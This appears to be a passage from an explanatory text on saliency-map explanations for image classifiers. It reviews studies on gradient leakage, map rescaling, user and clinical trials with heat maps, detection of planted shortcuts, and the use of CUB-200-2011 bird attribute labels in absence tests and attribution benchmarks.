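where one of the five numbers is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are 0. The gradient is 1 at every position because adding a signal anywhere would change the score. The four empty positions nevertheless contribute nothing to the present score. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people use these maps to find what matters in the image in front of them. A developer looking at the BlockMNIST maps could wrongly conclude that the network relies on the patch as a shortcut.

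Zhou and colleagues' rule for scoring watermark maps would accept marks in both blocks, since the digit can appear in either. But a block without a digit is not evidence for either class, whereas an empty watermark rectangle is.

The same sum may explain why robust training helps. In the experiment with ten numbers, the robust network had to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each number. If it added up the five positions, an adversary could shift the total by $5 \times 0.35 = 1.75$ and reverse the answer. If values between −0.35 and 0.35 had no effect on its output, the adversary could only reduce the signal from 1 to 0.65, and the answer would stay the same. The gradient at the empty positions would also be zero. The robust network's map did single out the signal, but Shah and colleagues leave open exactly how robust training suppresses leakage in general.

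It is harder to explain why the maps highlighted the BlockMNIST patch but not the baboon. This might be because Yona and Greenfeld started from a network already trained on ImageNet, or because their irrelevant photograph changed from image to image while the BlockMNIST patch was always the same. They also relied on a few example maps from a network with only 77 per cent accuracy.

With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels contain no evidence, so Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR. They trained one set of new networks on only the $k$ per cent of pixels with the largest gradients and another on the $k$ per cent with the smallest, and compared their accuracy:

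$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when $k$ was below about 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for recognising the object than those with the largest. The difference was positive for robust networks. It was also positive for ordinary networks trained on photographs of house numbers, so the failure is not universal. Like ROAR, the comparison assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original.

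### Maps for a class that isn't in the image

If a user asks for a "red-winged blackbird" map of a photograph of a sailing boat, some part of the sail may really raise the blackbird score a little. The map is then right to mark that part, but the viewer also needs to know how small the effect is, which the usual display doesn't show.

Before colouring a map, programs commonly divide it by its own largest absolute value:

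$$\tilde M_i = \frac{M_i}{\max_j |M_j|}.$$

Suppose the largest attribution is 4 in one map, on the blackbird's wing, and 0.04 in another, on the sail. After each map is divided by its largest value, both attributions are 1 and get the same bright colour. In a Grad-CAM map that is otherwise zero, a single cell slightly above zero would become the brightest spot.

The loss is especially clear for a gradient map of a class's probability. The derivative of the softmax is

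$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

The factor $P_c$ is the same for every pixel. If the network gives "blackbird" a probability of one in 10,000, this factor makes the whole map very faint, as it should be. Dividing by the largest value cancels $P_c$ exactly.

Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to between −1 and 1 and noted that this hides the total of an integrated-gradients map. They argued that the total would not affect how people perceive the picture. That may be true when people compare two pictures, but someone deciding whether there is any evidence for a class needs the total.

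A colour scale shared between images would help with integrated gradients, whose values add up to a difference in output, although a total near zero may hide large positive and negative contributions that cancel out. With plain gradients, a shared scale could mislead. The gradients can be tiny when the network is very confident about a blackbird, so the blackbird's map could be fainter than the boat's. Showing the class score beside the map avoids this confusion with any method.

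### Can people tell that a map is for the wrong class?

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people an animal photograph with four maps, one for each of the network's four highest-ranked classes. Only one of these animals was in the photograph, and participants had to pick its map. They knew about machine learning but had not worked with explanation methods. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

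| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 35.8% |
| Gradient | 31.7% |
| FullGrad | 23.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 22.2% |

Contrastive excitation backpropagation counts evidence for other classes as negative, and FullGrad adds the gradients of the network's bias terms. Even with Grad-CAM, people chose a map for an absent animal more than half the time. The maps may still have been faithful, since similar animals share features and a network may rely on the background. Samuel and colleagues also suspect that very fine detail made some maps harder to read.

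A second experiment used photographs that the network had misclassified. Participants saw a map for the true class beside one for the wrong class the network had chosen, and rated how much they agreed that the maps justified the mistake, from 1 to 5 with 3 as neutral. The average ratings of nine methods ranged from 3.11 for integrated gradients to 3.38 for GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses gradients. These differences are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation above 1 for every method.

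Samuel and colleagues treat a higher rating as a sign of reliability, but a map could get a higher rating either because it correctly shows what misled the network or because it outlines the animal and looks reasonable for any class. Adding maps from an edge detector or a network with random weights would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

### Doctors and healthy eyes

Highlighting evidence where there is none can have more serious consequences in medicine. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-level severity scale. They worked unaided, with a model's predicted grades, or with the grades and a heat map. Grades plus heat maps improved accuracy for patients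 with the disease (P < 0.001) but reduced it for patients without it (P = 0.006).

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), another summary of the study, gives slightly different numbers of doctors and images. It reports accuracy on diseased eyes of 47.5 per cent for unaided doctors, 56.9 per cent with grades and 61.5 per cent with grades and heat maps, so most of the improvement came from the grades. The grades may also partly explain the drop in accuracy on healthy eyes, if that drop was measured against unaided doctors.

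Sayres and colleagues also measured how well the doctors detected moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of these cases they caught, and specificity is the share of other eyes they correctly cleared.

| Assistance | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades and heat map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The study reports a rise in sensitivity but no corresponding drop in specificity. This is compatible with the lower accuracy on healthy eyes, because a doctor who grades a healthy eye as mildly diseased makes an error on the five-level scale but still places it below the threshold for moderate disease.

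Small changes in specificity matter when most patients are healthy. If 100 of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, then by the table's averages, adding heat maps to the grades would find about one more of these patients and wrongly flag about five more of the others. The confidence intervals overlap, so these differences could be due to chance.

One possible explanation for the harm is that doctors mistook bright spots on the maps for lesions, though the results do not establish this. When the model correctly answers "no retinopathy", there is no lesion to mark, but a map rescaled to its own maximum still has a brightest spot.

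*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, lists the presence of a target as one factor that determines whether maps help. Its only evidence for this factor is the study by Sayres and colleagues. An earlier review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reports the same study, so its agreement is not independent support.

Other research makes the result plausible. Müller found that maps often made people more likely to agree with a model, including when it was wrong, and usually didn't improve experts' classification of medical images. A study of bone fractures used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present or absent. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heat maps, so colouring the evidence for absence may not be enough to solve the problem.

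Müller excluded several studies of target detection because they compared doctors with and without the whole AI system, so they could not separate the effect of the map from that of the model's answer. More recently, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, in *An Inherently Interpretable AI model improves Screening Speed and Accuracy*, reported faster and more accurate screening for early diabetic retinopathy with a model that produces its evidence map as part of its calculation. An overall gain like this can hide worse performance on healthy eyes unless the trial reports results for healthy and diseased eyes separately.

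## Can maps reveal a learned shortcut on images that lack it?

The doctors in these trials knew what a retinal lesion looks like, but someone who audits a classifier for shortcuts often doesn't know what to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's printed tag, which she doesn't know about. If none of the X-rays she inspects has the tag, the maps can help her find the shortcut only if it leaves some trace in them.

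### How easily can a sample miss the shortcut?

One well-known shortcut is a watermark on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a public image collection. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, put its frequency at about 20 per cent of the horse training images, citing earlier work. If a share $p$ of the images carries the mark, a random sample of $n$ images misses it entirely with probability

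$$(1-p)^n.$$

For ten horse images, this is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. The auditor needs 14 images to bring the risk below 5 per cent.

This assumes that she already suspects the horse class. Suppose instead that she samples from all classes, that horses make up a twentieth of the collection, and that no other class has the watermark. Then only 1 per cent of the images carry it, so a sample of ten misses it 90 per cent of the time, and she needs 299 images to bring that risk below 5 per cent. If her images come from a different source that never used the watermark, no sample of any size will contain it.

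### Networks with a verified shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and classifying dogs into ten breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each shortcut identified a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, every pre-puberty training image carried the tag.

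They then checked, without using any maps, that the networks had learned the shortcut. Let $f(x)$ be the class that a network predicts for a clean image $x$, and let $x^{+s}$ be the same image with signal $s$ added. For the class $j$ that the signal identifies, the spurious score is

$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(x^{+s}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

The score measures how often adding the tag changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" on hand images without the tag that it had assigned to other age groups. A network that scored above 0.85 counted as a shortcut model. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

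The researchers compared maps from the two kinds of model in several ways:

| Measure | Maps under test | Compared with | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut model, image with the signal | An ideal map that marks only the signal | The map finds the signal |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut model, clean image | Normal model, clean image | The map gives no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with the signal | Shortcut model, image with the signal | The map makes a normal model look suspect |
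| False alarm, ideal map | Normal model, image with the signal | An ideal map that marks only the signal | The map marks a signal the model ignores |

They measured similarity with SSIM, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. They counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Two images of random noise scored less than 0.00023.

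### Do the maps of clean images look normal?

For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the average scores were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

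Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of these methods, when applied to clean images, reveals that a model relies on an unknown tag. The cause-for-concern scores directly support this only for guided backpropagation, which also did badly in the randomization checks. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their maps of clean hands did differ between the shortcut model and the normal one.

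An auditor would still struggle to use the difference. She has only the suspect network and no normal one to compare it with. Even with both, she would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ, because retraining a network from new random weights also changes its maps. The cause-for-concern measure does not include that comparison. And if the difference were spread over the finger bones, she would have no reason to suspect a hospital tag.

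A high cause-for-concern score also does not prove that a map is unfaithful. The tag identifies only the pre-puberty hands, so the network must still use the bones to tell a toddler's hand from an adult's. On a clean adult X-ray, a correct map may therefore mark the same bones for the shortcut model as for the normal one.

The false-alarm results are more damaging. The normal model ignored the tag, yet its gradient maps had a similarity of 0.56 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, compared with 0.65 for the shortcut model's maps. For the dog breeds, the normal model scored higher than the shortcut model, at 0.76 and 0.71. Some of this similarity may come from large dark areas shared with the ideal map, but that doesn't help an auditor tell the two models apart. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

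Background blur was harder to detect even when it was present. The known-signal scores for hand X-rays ranged from 0.13 to 0.21, so an auditor who knew about the blur would hardly have found it in the maps. But the size of this failure is uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

### What did people conclude from the maps?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a SmoothGrad map. The second was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies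 through example images. The third was a list of the training images with the most influence on the prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

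Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the shortcut model, and only when warned. Among unwarned participants, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a 4. The maps seem to have made people less confident in the faulty model without convincing them to reject it.

The paper describes the participants as practitioners, but 99 of the 200 reported limited or no familiarity with machine learning. The 16 conditions combined four displays, two models and two sets of instructions, but did not vary whether the images contained the signal. The study is therefore better evidence about the value of a warning than about what people can learn from images without the signal.

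### Can a computer see what people miss?

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human auditor with a second classifier, which predicts from one explanation whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is chance level, a baseline that the cause-for-concern measure lacks.

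The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{maps of normal models},\ \text{maps of shortcut models}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same maps equally often and 1 if their maps never coincide. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

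They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artefacts: a small square in the top-left corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artefact they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones from different starting weights. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 30 of each, using new images. For integrated-gradients maps, its accuracy was:

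| Collection and artefact | Clean image, shortcut class | Clean image, other classes | Image with artefact, shortcut class | Image with artefact, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
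| 3dshapes, noise | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Maps of clean images can therefore contain a good deal of information about a shortcut. On dSprites, clean images from the class that had carried the artefact were much more useful than those from other classes. This makes sense because the artefact's absence should be evidence against only that class.

The near-perfect results for other classes on 3dshapes are harder to explain. Cardozo and colleagues also drew artificial "ideal" heat maps, which mark the stripe, or the place where it should have been, only when it matters to the shortcut model. On clean images from other classes, these ideal maps gave an accuracy of 0.49, no better than guessing, while real maps from 3dshapes gave almost 1.00. The second classifier must have found differences that the ideal maps did not include, though Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of them. It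 may have detected some general effect of training on altered images, such as weaker attention to shape, rather than the shortcut itself.

The same experiments show that SSIM is a poor guide to whether maps can reveal a shortcut. On 3dshapes with the square, the maps of the two kinds of model had a cause-for-concern similarity of 0.83, high enough to suggest that no warning was possible, yet the second classifier was right every time. In the test with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.996 and the ideal maps 0.991, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found near-zero similarity between random images. SSIM contains small constants that push it towards 1 when both images have little contrast for their assumed brightness range, so the two groups may have scaled their images differently. It is therefore unsafe to apply one paper's labels, such as "weak" or "high", to the other's scores.

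Cardozo and colleagues present their method as a way to evaluate explanations for unknown shortcuts, but they trained the second classifier using 70 models that had the same shortcut it later had to detect. An auditor would have to suspect a shortcut, such as a hospital tag, before training 70 networks to rely on it. To find an unknown shortcut, the classifier would have to recognise networks that rely on a shortcut it wasn't trained on, such as stripes when it was trained on corner squares, and these results don't test that.

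*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes an experiment on a sign that might be easier to interpret, a drop in attribution to the real concepts in an image. It trains a series of classifiers, varying the share of images that contain a coloured block from 0 to 100 per cent, with one colour per class. As the classifiers rely more on the block, a good explanation method should attribute less to the real concepts. This would not require a map to mark a missing block, but an auditor with a single classifier has no series to compare it with.

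### Does the map mark the place where the shortcut should be?

A map of a clean image is most likely to reveal a learned shortcut when the shortcut is a mark in a fixed position. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a translucent watermark in the same spot on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs had the watermark. In a second set, half of each had it, so it did not help distinguish cats from dogs. The third set had no watermarks.

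The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. When the test images had the same bias, they rated a random dog as more doglike than a random cat 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 86 per cent on clean images and 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution inside the watermark area by the average for the whole image, ignoring signs:

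$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean of } |s_i| \text{ in the watermark area}}{\text{mean of } |s_i| \text{ in the whole image}}.$$

On clean images, the ratio was close to 1 for all three kinds of network and all five map methods, which included integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. The area where the watermark would have been looked no more important than the rest of the photograph, whether or not the network had learned to use the watermark. On watermarked images, the ratio was about 2 for all three kinds of network, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether the watermark was informative in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation in the ratio across the first two sets of networks.

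This agrees with the false alarms in the X-ray experiment. One cause may be that SHAP's maps depended heavily on how the computer stored brightness. Clark and colleagues repeated the study with dark pixels stored as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones, which left the pictures and the networks' performance essentially the same. SHAP now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

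A small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes Birchfield produced with an AI model, gave the opposite result on clean images. A network learned to distinguish cats from cars in very small photographs. Every car photograph in the training set had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner. The network classified 98 per cent of test images correctly when they had the square and 63 per cent when they didn't.

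The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the empty corner on 92 per cent of clean images, and that of the gradient map on 56 per cent. The corner covers 2.4 per cent of the picture, so chance can't explain these rates. Birchfield also tested a normal network as a control. Its maps never peaked in the corner on marked images, but Birchfield doesn't report how often they did on clean ones.

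The different training data may account for much of the disagreement. In the lecture notes, every car had the white square and no cat did, so an empty corner was strong evidence for "cat". In the study by Clark and colleagues, a fifth of the dogs had no watermark and a fifth of the cats had one, so a clean photograph was weaker evidence. The measures also differ, since a map can peak at one point in an area whose average attribution is ordinary. The lecture notes' result is weak evidence because it comes from one network, but it suggests an easy check. An auditor could average the maps of many clean images and look for a bright spot that stays in the same place while the subjects change.

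### Combining many maps

Averaging attribution by position does not work if the shortcut appears in different places in different images. For this case, Hinns and Martens use a segmentation program to divide each photograph into named parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". A second program calculates the average attribution in each part, ranks the parts, and combines the ranks over many images.

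How the program averages ranks across images affects how important a rare shortcut looks. Suppose a watermark appears in only 20 per cent of the images and ranks second in each of them, and every image has 11 other parts. If the average covers only the images with a watermark, its rank is 2. If the program gives a missing part the last place, 12, the average becomes $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 12 = 10$, and the shortcut looks unimportant. Hinns and Martens calculate both averages.

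They tested the method on horses and zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some zebra images. When 10 per cent of the zebra training images had a watermark, the watermark ranked last of the 12 parts. At 15 per cent it ranked second, after the eyes. At 25 per cent it ranked first, although watermarks still changed the network's accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. The maps therefore revealed the shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy.

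However, every test image in this experiment had a watermark, and the researchers had given the segmentation program the word "watermark" in advance. The percentages refer only to the training images. Clean photographs would have no watermark to rank, and an auditor who didn't suspect a watermark would have had no reason to name one. The method makes it practical to review hundreds of images, which greatly reduces the sampling risk, but some of those images must contain the shortcut.

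*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) has the same limitation. It studies classifiers that combine images with text, and its method flags a prediction if the balance between the two is unusual for the model. At the stricter of two thresholds, the method flagged every planted image shortcut, 73.8 per cent of the text shortcuts, and none of the inputs without a shortcut. Not flagging a clean input is correct in that test, because a shortcut can't have driven the prediction. But if an auditor had only clean inputs, the absence of flags would make a faulty model look sound.

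*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) deals with unknown shortcuts that vary between images. It groups maps with similar spatial patterns, then intervenes on the regions they mark inside the trained network to see whether performance changes. This gives evidence of whether the network uses those regions, which the maps alone can't provide, since maps of the cat and dog photographs highlighted the watermarks even for networks that had never learned to use them.

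## What can CUB-200-2011 show about missing features?

The experiments with planted tags and watermarks required edited images. In ordinary photographs of wild birds, some cues are already missing because the bird has turned away or a branch covers its tail. CUB-200-2011 is useful here because people labelled which parts of the bird are visible in each photograph and what those parts look like.

### What the workers labelled

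*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr, with about 60 for most species. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, drew a box around each bird. Five workers per photograph also clicked on the centre of each of 15 parts, such as the beak, the tail and each wing, or reported that the part wasn't visible. The dataset gives the median of the positions they chose.

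The workers also marked each of 312 attributes as present or absent. The attributes form 28 groups, mostly colours, patterns and shapes of particular parts. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), only one worker labelled each photograph's attributes, and the workers were not bird experts. They rated their certainty on a scale from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). Wah and colleagues warned that part and attribute labels contain more errors and subjective judgement than species labels.

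### An absence test without editing

One of the 200 species is the scissor-tailed flycatcher, which has a very long forked tail. To test whether a network recognises the bird by its tail, and whether a saliency map shows this, a tester can compare photographs in which the tail is visible with photographs in which it is hidden. The hidden-tail photographs need no filler pixels, and the network was probably trained on similar ones, so they are less unusual inputs than a photograph with a blacked-out square.

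The two groups differ in more than the tail. The tail is often hidden because the bird faces the camera, which also changes how much of its back and breast are visible. The tester can pair photographs from the two groups in which the other 14 parts have the same visibility and similar positions. Birds with hidden tails may also be more likely to sit among leaves. To check, she can blank out the bird's bounding box in both groups and see whether the backgrounds alone get similar scores.

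Sex and plumage matter more for the red-winged blackbird, which is also in the dataset. Females are streaky brown without a bright red patch, so comparing birds with and without the patch may mean comparing males with females. The dataset doesn't label sex or age, so someone who knows birds would have to add those labels. The best comparison for a male showing his patch is a male in a similar pose whose black feathers cover it.

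A second species helps to separate the tail's effect from that of the pose. The least flycatcher, another of the 200 species, has an ordinary tail. Let $\bar S$ be the average score that a group of photographs gets for its own species. The tester computes

$$D = (\bar S_{\text{visible}} - \bar S_{\text{hidden}})_{\text{scissor-tailed}} - (\bar S_{\text{visible}} - \bar S_{\text{hidden}})_{\text{least}}.$$

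If the scissor-tailed flycatcher's score falls from 9 to 5 and the least flycatcher's from 8 to 7, then $D = 4 - 1 = 3$. The calculation assumes that poses hiding the tail affect both scores equally in other respects.

The small number of photographs per species is a serious limit. The usual test set has 5,794 images, or about 29 per species. If a tenth of them hide the tail, the tester has only about three per species. She could pool several species with distinctive tails, or train several networks and leave out different photographs each time. She should also know what data the network was pretrained on, because Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have been trained on some of the test images.

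After comparing the scores, the tester can check whether the maps highlight the tail when it is visible, and whether they highlight it more strongly for the species whose score depends on it. She can't count it as an error when a map doesn't highlight a hidden tail.

The tester must also decide which pixels belong to the tail, since the dataset gives only a point. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) draws a square with 10-pixel sides around each worker's click. *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017) assigns every pixel in the bird's box to the nearest part and treats everything outside the box as a sixteenth region, "context". For a long, thin tail, the square would miss most of the feathers, while the nearest-part region would include a lot of sky. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023)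 measures how far a map's highlights are from the point, which requires no region.

### What does "absent" mean?

An "absent" label may mean that the worker couldn't see the part, that the bird was atypical of its species, or that the worker made a mistake. The table shows four photographs of red-winged blackbirds and the labels a worker might give them.

| Photograph | Wing visible? | "Red wing" | Certainty |
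|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves hide both wings | No | Absent | Not observable |
| Black feathers cover a male's patch | Yes | Absent | Definitely |
| The bird is a brown female | Yes | Absent | Definitely |
| The worker calls a visible red patch orange | Yes | Absent | Definitely |

The labels identify only the first case. In the last case the cue is present, so a network that uses the patch should still give a high score. A tester who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the patch.

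The visibility labels can also conflict with the attribute labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a bird's head for which the worker still marked body and tail attributes as present.

Certainty ratings are also coarse, because each one covers a whole group of attributes. If a worker was only "probably" sure about wing colour, the rating does not show which colours were in doubt. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, therefore collected new labels, called CUB-S, that let people give a probability for each option. For an absence test, it would be safer still to have several people look at every selected photograph.

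### One attribute list for a whole species

Many researchers use a version of the dataset that cannot support an absence test. They study concept bottleneck models, which score each attribute, such as "curved beak", and then predict the species from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* replaced each photograph's labels with the majority labels for its species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets it, including those that originally lacked it. The paper then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

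The vote was meant to reduce noise, since one worker may call a belly red and another rufous, a reddish brown. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirms that voting improves overall performance. But voting also gives a blackbird with hidden wings the same label as one showing its patch. As *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* points out, a model trained on such labels does not learn whether an attribute is visible in a particular photograph. The original dataset keeps more detail. According to its documentation, reposted by the GitHub user shiyegao, one file lists the percentage of judgements in which people considered each attribute present in each species.

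Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the attribute labels for a species match the labels for individual photographs. Across all pairings of an image with one of the 112 attributes, the labels agreed about 82 per cent of the time. When they kept only the labels with the highest certainty, about 55 per cent of the pairs, agreement rose only to 84 per cent. They conclude that the mismatch is structural and not mainly due to unsure workers.

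That conclusion is plausible, but workers rated their own certainty, and someone who doesn't know birds can be quite sure that a rufous belly is red. The 82 per cent therefore includes both real differences between birds and mistakes, and doesn't show which of two conflicting labels is right.

This level of agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because most attributes are absent from most birds. If a worker marks 25 of the 112 attributes as present, a list that marks every attribute absent would still agree with the other 87 labels, or 78 per cent of the total.

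In 64 to 65 per cent of the conflicts, the worker marked an attribute as present but the species label was "absent". A hidden part would normally cause the opposite conflict, so hidden parts are not the main source. A "present" mark can conflict with an "absent" label when a minority of a species' birds have different plumage, or when workers use different words for the same colour. If 40 per cent of workers call a species' belly red, 35 per cent rufous and 25 per cent brown, no colour gets a majority. All three are then labelled "absent" for the species, and every worker's choice conflicts with the species labels.

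Concept bottleneck models trained on the species labels match those labels about 95 per cent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that followed the evidence in each photograph would match only about 82 per cent of them, so these models must be recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes. Their argument assumes that the workers were usually right. If many conflicts are workers' mistakes, a model that examined each photograph could also exceed 82 per cent.

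### How much do the attributes reveal about the species?

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the 112 labels for each photograph, without the image. The best, a small neural network, named the right species for 37.5 per cent of the test photographs. Guessing would be right 0.5 per cent of the time, so the labels are informative about species. But common concept bottleneck models reach more than 70 per cent from the images.

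The gap does not prove that those models ignore the attributes. Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5 per cent a reference point, not an upper limit, because the labels are noisy and don't capture differences of degree. A network can use the exact shade of a wing or the length of a beak relative to the head, while the classifier gets only "present" or "absent" for each attribute. The classifier also had only about 24 training examples per species, so more examples might have improved it.

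The choice of attributes lowers the figure further because the filter removes attributes found in fewer than 10 species, and such attributes are especially useful for telling species apart.

An accurate network probably uses visual information not covered by the attribute labels. So if a map in an absence test highlights something other than the labelled attribute, the network may have used the highlighted feature.

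### Species that differ in known parts

This possibility affects a benchmark in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021). Kim, Choe and colleagues used the attribute labels to predict where a map should be bright. They reasoned that if two species differ in only one attribute, the cue that separates them must be on the part with that attribute.

For species A and B, let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the sets of attributes that each species has. Kim and colleagues took the attributes that belong to only one of the two,

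$$S_A \triangle S_B = (S_A \cup S_B) \setminus (S_A \cap S_B),$$

and assigned each to one of seven body parts. By this method, the fish crow and Brandt's cormorant differ in the head and wing. They then marked the expected region in each photograph by assigning pixels to the nearest labelled part. They kept the pairs that differ in at most three parts, which left 191 of the 19,900 possible pairs: 31 that differ in one part, 64 in two and 96 in three.

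For each photograph of either species, they computed a map for A and a map for B and took the absolute difference, $|s^A - s^B|$. This is meant to remove regions that matter equally to both species. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that a wing can count towards both species but more strongly towards one.

The benchmark partly tests absence, because some of its photographs show the relevant part without the other species' attribute. For example, a good map should mark a crow's head even though it lacks the cormorant's features. But with the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether the head counts for or against the crow, and the results don't separate the two species' photographs.

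CALM, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, changes the network so that it produces its own map. For every location $z$, it computes the joint probability that the decisive cue is there and that the class is $y$. The class probability is the sum over all locations:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y, z \mid x).$$

CALM has two versions, which differ in how the network learns the cue's unknown location. CALM-ML directly maximises the probability of the correct class. CALM-EM uses the network's current estimate of the cue's location as a training target. The comparison also included CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM shows the class score at each location before the network averages over locations.

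Kim and colleagues scored the maps by average precision, which is 100 if every pixel in the expected region ranks above every pixel outside it.

| Method | All pairs | One part differs | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-EM | 34.3 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 29.6 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 |
| CALM-ML | 27.3 | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 |
| Variance of gradients | 21.4 | 16.7 | 21.1 | 23.1 |
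| SmoothGrad | 16.5 | 11.8 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 15.7 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 17.3 |
| Gradient | 13.9 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 15.3 |

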